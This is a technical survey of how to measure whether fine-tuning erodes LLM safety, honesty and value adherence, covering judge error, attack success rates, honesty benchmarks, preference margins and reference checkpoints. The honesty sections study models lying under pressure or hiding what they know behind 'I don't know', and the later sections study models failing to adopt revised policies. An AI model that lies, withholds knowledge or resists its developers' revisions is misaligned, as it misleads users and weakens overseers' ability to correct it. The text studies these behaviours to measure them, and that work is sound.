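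Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity (s), specificity (c) and s + c − 1 for each model, along with the difference in s + c − 1 and its confidence interval. A difference near zero doesn't by itself justify using the same correction for both models. If sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, s + c − 1 stays at 0.85, but at a true rate of 10% the observed rate rises from 13.5% to 18.5%.

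### How fine-tuning can change the judge's errors

Style alone can have this effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as stories. Human labellers gave every story the same label as the original answer. Llama Guard 3 flagged 58 of the stories as harmful, compared with 54 of the originals. The judge supplied with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, flagged 39 of the stories, compared with 55 of the originals, mainly because it missed 12 more of the harmful ones. A change of four answers in a hundred is weak evidence about Llama Guard, but the drop of 16 is harder to dismiss. A checkpoint that had only learned to tell stories would look safer under the HarmBench judge.

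Fine-tuning on short answers causes a more extreme problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these replies as unsafe. After this training, the measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-3-8B. Training Qwen-3-4B on mathematics instead lowered its rate to 8.5%.

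An answer of just "C" would not help a poisoner, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute these readings to lost capability that the judge mistook for lost safety. They give no corrected rate, so the true change is unknown. They recommend that every safety score be accompanied by the perplexity of the answers, which rises when the text stops making sense. They also suggest putting the harmful requests into the format of the new task, since a model that answers in letters can still pick a harmful option from a list.

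The judge and its instructions also have to stay the same across checkpoints. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. A developer who reworded the judge's prompt between M0 and M3 could therefore change the measured rate by that much even if the model's answers stayed the same.

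Fixing the prompt keeps such a change out of the comparison, but the size of the measured difference still depends on the prompt's wording. DeepSeek V3's rate was 10.1 points above GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32.3 points above it under another. Zhang had no human labels to show which was more accurate. Much of the disagreement came from requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the set. The rate for these requests changed by up to 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment didn't change. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm would show where a difference depends on the wording.

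### Other conditions for comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues require two things for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates, that the rates estimate the same underlying quantity and that each measures it validly. Judge error breaks the second condition. Rates based on different numbers of tries per request commonly break the first. Some studies sample one answer per request, while others sample many and count the attack as a success if any answer is harmful. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose fine-tuning raises p from 1% to 2% on every request. The attack success rate then rises by 1 percentage point with one try, but from 39% to 64% with 50 tries.

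The effect is large in practice. An earlier study reported a success rate of 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 prompts, with one answer per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt on the same set, using a setting that makes the output more random, and found at least one success on 83% of the prompts. Their judge was not identical to the earlier one, but they expected the two to agree on most answers. Every rate should therefore be reported with the number of tries and the sampling settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training, which is a reason to repeat runs.

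The requests also have to be harmful. One of those 160 prompts was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If M0 refuses such a request and M1 answers it, the attack success rate goes up, although the model has only become less over-cautious. Even with sounder test sets, the direction of the change can depend on which set is used. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, its harm rate was well below M0's on one set of harmful requests and above it on another. An average over several sets, like the one in *Unforgotten Safety*, can hide such differences.

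### Points, ratios and log-odds

Rates cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the same change in percentage points can mean different things. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the number of harmful answers by five, while a rise from 50% to 54% increases it by only 8%. Odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate, express this difference. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

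| Attack success rate | Change in points | Ratio of attack success rates | Retention ratio (unflagged answers) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | +4 | 5.00 | 0.96 | +1.65 |
| 50% to 54% | +4 | 1.08 | 0.92 | +0.16 |

Which change looks worse depends on the ratio. The first ratio compares harmful answers, which became five times as common in the top row. The retention ratio compares answers the judge did not flag, and the model in the bottom row lost a larger share of those. Log-odds avoid this ambiguity because counting unflagged answers instead of flagged ones only reverses the sign.

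The choice of scale can decide which model comes out ahead. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave three models safety training and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. These are the results for their baseline method:

| Model | Harmful rate at M0 | Harmful rate after fine-tuning | Change in points | Retention ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
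| Alpaca | 66.32% | 86.79% | +20.5 | 0.39 | +1.2 |
| Vicuna | 7.56% | 48.53% | +41.0 | 0.56 | +2.4 |
| Mistral | 0.06% | 75.40% | +75.3 | 0.25 | +8.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Vicuna retained its safety best. The retention ratio supports this conclusion, but Alpaca lost only half as much safety as Vicuna when the loss is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Alpaca had little safety to lose, since only a third of its answers were safe at M0.

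A difference in percentage points is useful to a developer who wants to know how many more harmful answers users will get. A four-point increase means 40 more per thousand requests like those in the test, whatever the starting rate. Differences in points are also easy to average, which backward transfer requires. The ratio of attack success rates is useful for rare failures, such as a rise from one incident a week to five, but it is undefined if M0 had none. The retention ratio shows what share of the safe behaviour survived, and it means little if M0 showed little of that behaviour.

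Log-odds suit comparisons between models that start at different levels, but they work less well near 0% or 100%. Mistral's 0.06% amounts to about one harmful answer in three runs of 520 prompts, and the change of 8.5 depends heavily on that figure. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0%, and the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of both flagged and unflagged answers. With 240 prompts, going from no harmful answers to one then changes the log-odds by 1.1, as much as going from 50% to 75%.

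Judge error also distorts comparisons between compliance rates near zero. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 will on average report 5% compliance for a model that refuses everything. With the same sensitivity of 0.90 as before, a true rise from 1% to 5% appears as a rise from 5.9% to 9.3%. The measured rise of 3.4 percentage points is close to the true rise of 4, but the measured odds grow by a factor of only 1.6, compared with a true factor of 5.2. For rates that haven't been corrected for judge error, the safest default is therefore to report the difference in percentage points, along with both rates.

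### Binary labels and graded scores

With a yes-or-no label, a vague hint and a full set of instructions count as the same failure. Graded scores are meant to separate them. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and defined the harmful rate as the share of answers rated 3 or more. If an answer moves from 3 to 5, the mean rating rises but the harmful rate stays the same.

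In their results, the finer scale added little. Vicuna's mean rating rose from 1.28 to 2.85 during fine-tuning. If every answer had been rated either 1 or 5, the rates in the table above would have given means of 1.30 and 2.94. These are close to the actual means, which suggests that most answers were rated near one end of the scale or the other.

A graded score can still change a conclusion when it measures something different. Zhang and colleagues also compared an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B with one trained on fixed refusals. Llama Guard 3 flagged 92.5% of the first model's answers and 44.6% of the second's. But on StrongREJECT's rubric, which grades how much usable help an answer gives, the model trained to refuse had a slightly higher mean harm score (0.290 against 0.261), possibly because the uncensored model wrote many answers that were unsafe in content but of little use.

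Graded scores also have drawbacks. A mean rating treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and the correction for sensitivity and specificity applies only to binary labels. For comparing checkpoints, a binary rate is easier to check against human labels. Reporting the number of answers at each grade alongside that rate shows whether the harmful answers have become more useful.

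## Scoring honesty and value adherence when the right answer can change

A model should refuse to help a poisoner both before and after fine-tuning, so evaluators can use the same set of harmful requests at every checkpoint. Honesty is harder to score because the honest answer depends on what the model has learned, and fine-tuning changes that. Scoring value adherence presents a related problem because developers revise the behaviour they want.

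### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it is correct and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing the model's statement, its belief and the truth. The model is accurate when its belief matches the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another.

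TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is the usual proxy for honesty. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses it and multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. This product doesn't show how many answers are both truthful and informative. If half the answers are truthful and half are informative, the score is 25% whether every truthful answer is also informative or none is.

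A larger problem is that a correct answer takes both knowledge and honesty. For true-or-false propositions, let k be the share on which the model's belief is right, and h the share of its statements that match its belief. If h is the same for right and wrong beliefs, then

Share of true statements = k × h + (1 − k) × (1 − h)

The second term covers cases where the model misreports a false belief and so says something true by accident. Suppose k is 0.70 and h is 0.90 at M0, so 66% of the model's statements are true. If fine-tuning raises k to 0.80 and lowers h to 0.80, truthfulness rises to 68% even though honesty has fallen by 10 points. If fine-tuning instead lowers k to 0.60 and leaves h at 0.90, truthfulness falls to 58% even though the model is as honest as before.

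Models that know more are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. They compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model, so the results don't show what fine-tuning does, but they do show that a gain in accuracy is not evidence of a gain in honesty.

### Comparing statements with the model's own beliefs

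The MASK benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The experimenter also asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A language-model judge extracts the value the model commits to in each answer, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples, so judge error can distort a difference in honesty scores, as it can for refusal.

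This method measures beliefs afresh for every model, so when a model learns a new fact, its belief changes along with its statement and the new answer doesn't register as a lie. That makes the method well suited to comparing checkpoints. Its honesty score is less suitable because it is one minus the share of lies, which means evasive answers and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, lied on 26.6% of examples and so scored 73.4%. But no model in the comparison was openly honest on more than 46% of examples, so at least 27% of Claude's must have ended in evasion or no belief.

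Fine-tuning could change that share. In this invented case, the model has become vaguer:

| | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lie | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| M1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The honesty score rises by 10 points even though the model states its belief less often. Among examples with both a clear statement and a clear belief, the share of lies falls only from 43% to 40%. The score table should therefore include all three shares.

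One of MASK's six categories avoids the problem of changing knowledge. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes its prompts as privately giving the model the relevant facts and encouraging it to tell the user something else. Evaluators don't have to ask what the model believes, so these examples are also the easiest to repeat at every checkpoint.

### Admitting ignorance

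MASK covers lies under pressure, but a model can also bluff by making up an answer to a question it can't answer. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, call a model honest if it answers the questions it knows and admits it when it doesn't know. They sort answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know", and then compare the answers to the same questions before and after training. Each cell of their table has a number:

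| | Correct before | Wrong before | "I don't know" before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong after | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| "I don't know" after | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With N1 as the number of questions in cell 1, and so on, the scores are

Prudence = (N8 + N9) / (N5 + N6 + N8 + N9)

Over-conservativeness = N7 / (N1 + N4 + N7)

Honesty = ½ × [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)]

Among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, prudence is the share to which the trained model answers "I don't know". Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct answers that the trained model has replaced with "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" and a model that never says it both get an honesty score of 50%.

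Yang and colleagues separate changes in knowledge from dishonesty. They exclude newly correct answers (cells 2 and 3) from both scores. They treat wrong answers to questions the model used to get right (cell 4) as ordinary forgetting, which they track through accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 2 Chat 13B with general-knowledge questions. The original model had an honesty score of 50.0%, because it never admitted ignorance. Their best method raised this to 75.9%, with 67.7% prudence and 15.9% over-conservativeness, while accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers left honesty at 50.0%. It also lowered accuracy from 100% to 87.7% on a separate set of questions that the original model could answer. They suspect that this training taught the model to make up answers, since it was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of the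 training questions.

### When "I don't know" stops being honest

In a hypothetical test of 100 medical questions, the model at M0 can answer 60 correctly and does so. It says "I don't know" to 36 of the other 40 and makes up answers to 4. *BeHonest* (2024), a set of honesty tests, defines the self-knowledge rate as correct answers to known questions plus admissions of ignorance on unknown ones, divided by the total number of questions. For M0 this is 96%.

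Fine-tuning on medical texts then teaches the model the answers to 20 of those 40 questions, including 2 of the 4 it had bluffed on. One possible checkpoint gives the new answers and otherwise behaves as before. Another has learned the same facts but still responds exactly as M0 did. The table scores both in three ways:

| | Self-knowledge rate, labels fixed at M0 | Self-knowledge rate, knowledge re-measured | Honesty score of Yang and colleagues |
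|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| M1, gives the new answers | 78% | 98% | 95% |
| M1, still responds as M0 did | 96% | 78% | 95% |

With fixed labels, "I don't know" is still scored as the right response to all 40 questions. The checkpoint that uses its new knowledge therefore loses 18 points for honesty although it is no less honest, while the one that still says "I don't know" after learning the answers gets a perfect retention score. Yang and colleagues' score doesn't penalize the first checkpoint, because it leaves out newly correct answers. But it relies on M0's answers to establish what a model knows, so it can't reveal that the second checkpoint is withholding what it has learned.

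The opposite case is probably common, since fine-tuning on one subject often erodes knowledge of others. Suppose M1 has learned nothing new, has forgotten 10 of the 60 facts, and answers "I don't know" when asked about them. The rate with fixed labels drops to 86%. Yang and colleagues' score drops to 86.7%, because all ten "I don't know" answers fall in cell 7 and count as over-conservative. The rate stays at 96% when knowledge is re-measured.

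The remedy is to measure what the model knows at every checkpoint. To prepare their training data, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, and one of their methods treated a question as known if at least one of the ten was correct. Doing this for 1,000 questions at four checkpoints would add 40,000 answers to the 4,000 being scored. MASK requires four to six answers per example instead of one, and a judge has to read them all.

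The resulting labels are also noisy. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Two rounds of measurement on the same checkpoint would then give that question different labels almost half the time. A stricter threshold makes the labels for other questions noisy instead.

The prompt that measures knowledge should ask for a best guess, because if it invites "I don't know", an answer the model withholds would be counted as one it lacks. It also helps to report results separately for questions known at both checkpoints, at neither, and at only one. In the example, M1 admits ignorance on 18 of the 20 questions unknown at both checkpoints, the same 90% as M0.

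An easier option is to use questions that no training can make answerable, such as questions about things that don't exist. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, used several such sets. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. They also reported the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

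The difference in refusal rates between unanswerable and answerable questions is a safer retention score than F1, which can be badly misleading here. After fine-tuning on general questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an F1 of 35.5% on the set about non-existent concepts, and its refusal rates differed by 13.8 points. A repair method called Rehearsal raised F1 to 67.0% but cut the difference to 1.4 points. The repaired model probably refused nearly everything, since refusing every question in a half-unanswerable set gives an F1 of 66.7%.

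To look for knowledge that the answers don't reveal, Shi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's internal activations. The probe still worked well on the fine-tuned model, and just 60 updates of honesty training restored much of the lost honesty. They concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model's expression of ignorance but left its awareness intact. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model can use it, but the quick recovery also supports their conclusion. The loss still matters to users, because a fine-tuned model that bluffs misleads them even if its activations contain this information.

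### Rating answers against written values

One way to score value adherence is to have a judge rate answers against a developer's published specification of how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its Model Spec. The evaluation uses 596 prompts, each with a short rubric stating what counts as compliance for that prompt. In one, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so only a single haiku complies. A language model rates each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. As with graded harm scores, reports should give the ratings alongside the compliance rate, because that rate would not change if every median fell from 7 to 6.

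The wording of a specification can affect a model's score as much as the model's behaviour does. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against statements from three developers' specifications. Under one OpenAI statement, models should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, with a disclaimer. Judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. If OpenAI rewrote that statement, the scores could rise without any change in the answers. The study's main score also uses each developer's own model as the judge, so measuring retention would require a fixed judge.

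Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, recommends reporting each behaviour and sub-behaviour separately, and warns that a difference such as that between 95% and 98% may mean little. Separate reporting takes many prompts. Ahmed and colleagues used 20 per statement, so a single answer moves a statement's score by 5 points. A model that keeps its values on an easy test could also lose them on a harder one. Guo and Wolfe's prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, while *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and tries to get models to break them over several turns of conversation.

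### Preference accuracy and reward margins

Another approach leaves out the judge and the model's own answers. The experimenter takes a prompt with two ready-made answers, one that people preferred (the chosen answer) and one that they rejected, and calculates how probable the tested model finds each. The reward margin compares the result with that of a reference model:

Reward margin = β × [(log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)) − (log p_ref(chosen) − log p_ref(rejected))]

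Here p is the probability under the tested model, p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Suppose the reference model gives log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen answer and −38 to the rejected one, a gap of −2. The tested model gives −37 and −38, a gap of +1. With β at 0.3, the margin is 0.3 × (1 − (−2)) = 0.9.

Relative preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, with ties counting as half, so the reference model scores exactly 50%. A pair counts as a success whenever the gap has improved, for example from −5 to −1, even if the model still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability.

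Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used both scores to study what happens when a model learns one preference and then another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The original weights stayed fixed, and the training changed only a small set of added weights. The four settings were:

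- HH-RLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness pairs drawn from different kinds of prompts
- HelpSteer2, with pairs that differ in verbosity or coherence
- PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs that often contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer
- UltraFeedback, with pairs that differ in instruction following or honesty

They trained in both orders in each setting and always used the original model as the reference for evaluation, so margins from both stages are on the same scale. The table shows what happened to the preference the model learned first. The last column is the percentage change in accuracy above the neutral 50%.

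| Setting and order | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Change in margin | Accuracy, stage 1 to stage 2 | Change in accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | −23.6% | 67.0% to 61.4% | −33% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | −68.8% | 66.1% to 55.4% | −66% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | −6.7% | 86.1% to 80.1% | −17% |
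| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | −22.2% | 66.0% to 57.0% | −56% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | +20.3% | 95.6% to 95.9% | +1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | +97.7% | 67.3% to 57.4% | −57% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | +84.4% | 85.1% to 87.8% | +8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.331 | 13.114 | +146.0% | 82.4% to 84.1% | +5% |

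The largest loss of margin came when the model was trained on HH-RLHF for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. It lost 68.8% of its helpfulness margin, but its accuracy fell by only 10.7 points, from 66.1% to 55.4%. The retention ratio is 0.31 for the margin and 0.84 for raw accuracy. These ratios differ mostly because raw accuracy is measured from 0%, while a model with no preference beyond the original model's would score 50%. Measured from 50%, the model had gained 16.1 points and kept 5.4 of them, a ratio of 0.34.

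Margin and accuracy can still disagree after 50% is subtracted from accuracy. Coherence lost 22% of its margin but 56% of its accuracy above the neutral 50%. When helpfulness preceded harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin almost doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Margins have no upper limit, so large gains on a few pairs can outweigh small losses on many. For example, four pairs with margins of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 have a mean of 0.25 and an accuracy of 75%. If the margins change to 4, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the mean rises to 0.875 and the accuracy falls to 50%.

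Over the eight runs, mean backward transfer is +2.12 in margin but −4.6 points in accuracy. The positive figure comes almost entirely from UltraFeedback and from harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where margins are many times larger than in HH-RLHF. Mean margins from different datasets therefore should not be averaged together. Accuracy is the better default for measuring how many preferences survived, with the margin reported beside it to show how strong those preferences are.

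### Positive transfer and what it can mean

Retention also depends on whether the two preferences are compatible. This table gives the accuracy on the preference that the model learned second, before and after its own training stage:

| Setting | Second preference | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 51.2% | 59.8% |
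| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 45.3% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | 73.5% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.8% | 87.9% |

Subtracting 50% from the third column gives forward transfer relative to the original model. It ranges from −11.9 points for helpfulness in HH-RLHF to +35.8 for instruction following in UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, training first on either preference made the model worse on the other. On UltraFeedback, each training stage improved both preferences, so forward and backward transfer were both positive.

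On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone brought honesty accuracy to 84.3%, compared with 82.4% after training on honesty itself. Instruction-following accuracy was likewise slightly higher after honesty training than after instruction-following training. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as compatibility between the two objectives. A simpler explanation, that both sets of ratings mostly reflect the general quality of an answer, would also fit. The UltraFeedback pairs don't measure what the model believes, so a good retention score on them doesn't show that the model has stayed honest in the sense that MASK tests.

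### Which preferences the model loses

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs. They scored each pair by subtracting the rejected answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) from the chosen answer's, without a reference model. They sorted the pairs by their scores after stage 1 and divided them into quarters. The table shows the mean change in score for each quarter during stage 2, with the paper's signs reversed so that negative values mean loss.

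| First preference and setting | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, HH-RLHF | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| Helpful, HH-RLHF | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| Verbosity, HelpSteer2 | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| Coherence, HelpSteer2 | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
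| Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
| Helpful, PKU-SafeRLHF | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| Instructions, UltraFeedback | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| Honesty, UltraFeedback | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

In the HH-RLHF run with the largest loss, the weakest quarter of preferences didn't change on average and the strongest quarter lost most. Even there, 39.3% of pairs improved. In UltraFeedback the strongest quarter gained most, so a high starting score predicts a large change better than it predicts whether that change will be a gain or a loss.

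The verbosity row also shows that the sign can depend on the measure. The preference for longer answers weakened when measured by reward margin or accuracy, but most pairs improved on the per-token score. That score divides by length, which is a questionable choice when the preference is about length.

To test whether the second stage directly opposes the first, Bhandari and colleagues compared the weight changes that each objective would produce at the same moment. The changes were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.007 and +0.028, where −1 would mean exact opposition. Direct conflict is therefore an unlikely cause, although they measured it only in the added weights.

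All these scores come from fixed answers that the model did not write. A model can rank a safe answer above an unsafe one and still generate an unsafe answer itself, so preference scores supplement ratings of generated answers but can't replace them.

### Drift in values without a right answer

Contested questions may have no correct answer, but a developer may still want to know whether the model's position on them has changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 topics to a series of checkpoints, sampling five answers to each question. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, then averaged these probabilities by topic. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance's average probability between two checkpoints. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before that average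 comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Training the models to imitate example answers shifted their stances early, and sometimes by a large amount. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised support by 0.15 instead. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views, so a developer could cause this kind of drift unintentionally.

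Later preference training usually had little effect, although support on climate change rose by 0.27 with one algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to chosen and rejected answers that express similar values. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation shifted responses on immigration by 0.53 towards support. PPO, an algorithm that penalises departures from the starting model, produced no drift.

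The backward transfer formula can't measure the size of drift, because the probabilities of support, neutral and opposed always add up to 1 and their changes average to zero. If a model goes from 20% support, 70% neutral and 10% opposed to 50%, 40% and 10%, the mean change is zero, but half the sum of the absolute changes is 0.30, the share of probability that has moved. This measures drift, but to measure loss the developer has to state a target and check whether the model has moved away from it. If the target is 90% neutral, the model in the example has gone from 20 points short to 50 points short.

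### Intended revision and forgetting

The behavior a model is supposed to show can also change. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, December 2025) announced new principles for how OpenAI's models should treat users aged 13 to 17. A later model that answers a teenager differently may be following these principles, but scoring it by the old rules would count the difference as a loss. *Beyond Static Models* treats such changes as the main difference between continual alignment and ordinary continual fine-tuning.

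The opposite error is judging an old model by a new specification. Guo and Wolfe report that compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They expected some of this increase because the document had changed since the older models were trained. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the effect small. It also distinguishes training that has not yet caught up with a revision from training that accidentally teaches contrary behaviour, and only the second can be forgetting.

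Scoring both checkpoints under both specifications separates these cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 test prompts call for the same behaviour under the old and new specifications, and 20 call for different behaviour:

| | Compliant on the 80 unchanged prompts | Old behaviour on the 20 revised prompts | New behaviour on the 20 revised prompts | Score by old specification | Score by new specification |
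|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 76 | 18 | 2 | 94% | 78% |
| M1 | 72 | 5 | 15 | 77% | 87% |

The model's score fell 17 points under the old specification and rose 9 points under the new one. The forgetting is the 5-point drop on the unchanged prompts, from 95% to 90%. This drop is not visible in the overall score under the new specification because the gain from the successful revision outweighs it.

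The revised prompts need a separate score because keeping the old behaviour counts as failure on them, whereas it counts as success on the unchanged prompts. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) provides one, the override success rate. Among cases where the model's existing behaviour conflicts with a new policy, this is the share in which the model switches. The remaining share is the inertia. M0 conflicts with the new specification on 18 prompts. If M1 still complies on the other 2, it has switched on 13 of the 18, for an override success rate of 72% and an inertia of 28%.

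High retention can mean that a model is hard to correct. Barreto and colleagues found that models often fail to switch when the policy changes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether to remove or allow medical claims, then gave it a new policy in its instructions. The model followed a more permissive policy in 69.4% of conflicting cases, but a stricter one in only 10.2%. Fine-tuning on examples raised the rate for the stricter policy to 45.2%. For hate speech, however, fine-tuning towards a stricter policy lowered the success rate from 48.0% to 21.3%.

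A successful revision can also leave other properties almost unchanged. *Thomson* (2026) describes deliberately changing models' responses on disputed geopolitical topics. Scores for the intended stance rose by about 75 points out of 100, while the rate of refusing unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points. Scoring the models against their original stances would make the intended change look like a catastrophic loss of values, so the retention column should report the 0.8-point drop in refusals instead.

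Developers who update a model cheaply are more likely to mix forgetting with intended revisions. *PolicyAlign* (2026) notes that training only on data for a new policy risks forgetting the old ones, while full retraining costs too much. Sorting test prompts by whether the right answer has changed is easy when a developer adds a rule, but much harder when it rewrites the whole document. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the first set of principles that Anthropic used for this kind of training had fewer than 350 words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is far longer and contrasts following clear rules with cultivating good judgment. Two different answers may both comply with such a document, so people have to decide which answers each version permits for each test prompt. They should do this before seeing the new checkpoint's answers, or they may be tempted to count forgetting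 as an intended revision.

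## Choosing the reference checkpoint

The reference checkpoint is the one whose score we subtract to measure a loss or gain. The formulas for backward transfer and average forgetting each specify a reference, but a developer measuring alignment can choose among at least six, which can give very different results. In the invented example below, a model learned to refuse harmful requests, went through further alignment training that ended at M0, and then had three stages of fine-tuning that ended at M3. At M3 it refuses 88% of harmful requests.

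| Reference | Refusal rate | M3 minus reference | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, before alignment | 30% | +58 | How much of the effect of alignment training is left? |
| Score right after refusal training | 97% | −9 | How much has the model lost since it learned to refuse? |
| M0 | 95% | −7 | What has fine-tuning done to the aligned model? |
| Best score so far (M1) | 98% | −10 | How far is the model below its peak? |
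| Previous checkpoint (M2) | 91% | −3 | What did the latest stage do? |
| Outside standard | 90% (the minimum) | −2 | Is the model safe enough to use? |

M0 is the usual choice. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost safety, defines the severity of the loss as the fall in mean refusal rate from the instruction-tuned model. This reference suits a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning did, because it leaves out the two points the model lost between refusal training and M0. A team that wants to improve the alignment training needs those two points, so it should measure the fall from the score right after refusal training.

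That earlier reference has two weaknesses. First, a model that learned little can't forget much, which is why L2P had the best backward transfer in the *LifeAlign* comparison. Second, if each property has its own training stage, the reference scores come from different checkpoints. A model might refuse 97% of harmful requests after one stage and score 85% on honesty after another, even though no single checkpoint had both scores.

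### Gradual loss against the previous checkpoint

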